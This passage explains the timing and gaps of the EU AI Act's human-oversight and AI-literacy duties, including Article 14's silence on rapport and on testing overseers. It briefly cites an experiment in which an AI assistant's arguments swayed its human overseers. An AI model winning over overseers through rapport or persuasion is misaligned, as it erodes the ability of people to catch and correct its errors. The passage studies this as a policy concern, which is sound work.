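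These oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

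The same law weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which already applies. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now they have to take measures to support its development. It is unclear how much protection this change removes, because people with higher AI literacy scores in the flood-barrier experiment were more likely to follow the assistant's arguments.

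Article 14 mentions automation bias but not rapport, warmth or sympathy. It also does not specify how to prove that an overseer is sufficiently aware of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards for effective oversight are still difficult to define. An organization could plant outputs it knows are wrong and count how many its overseers catch, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires such a test.
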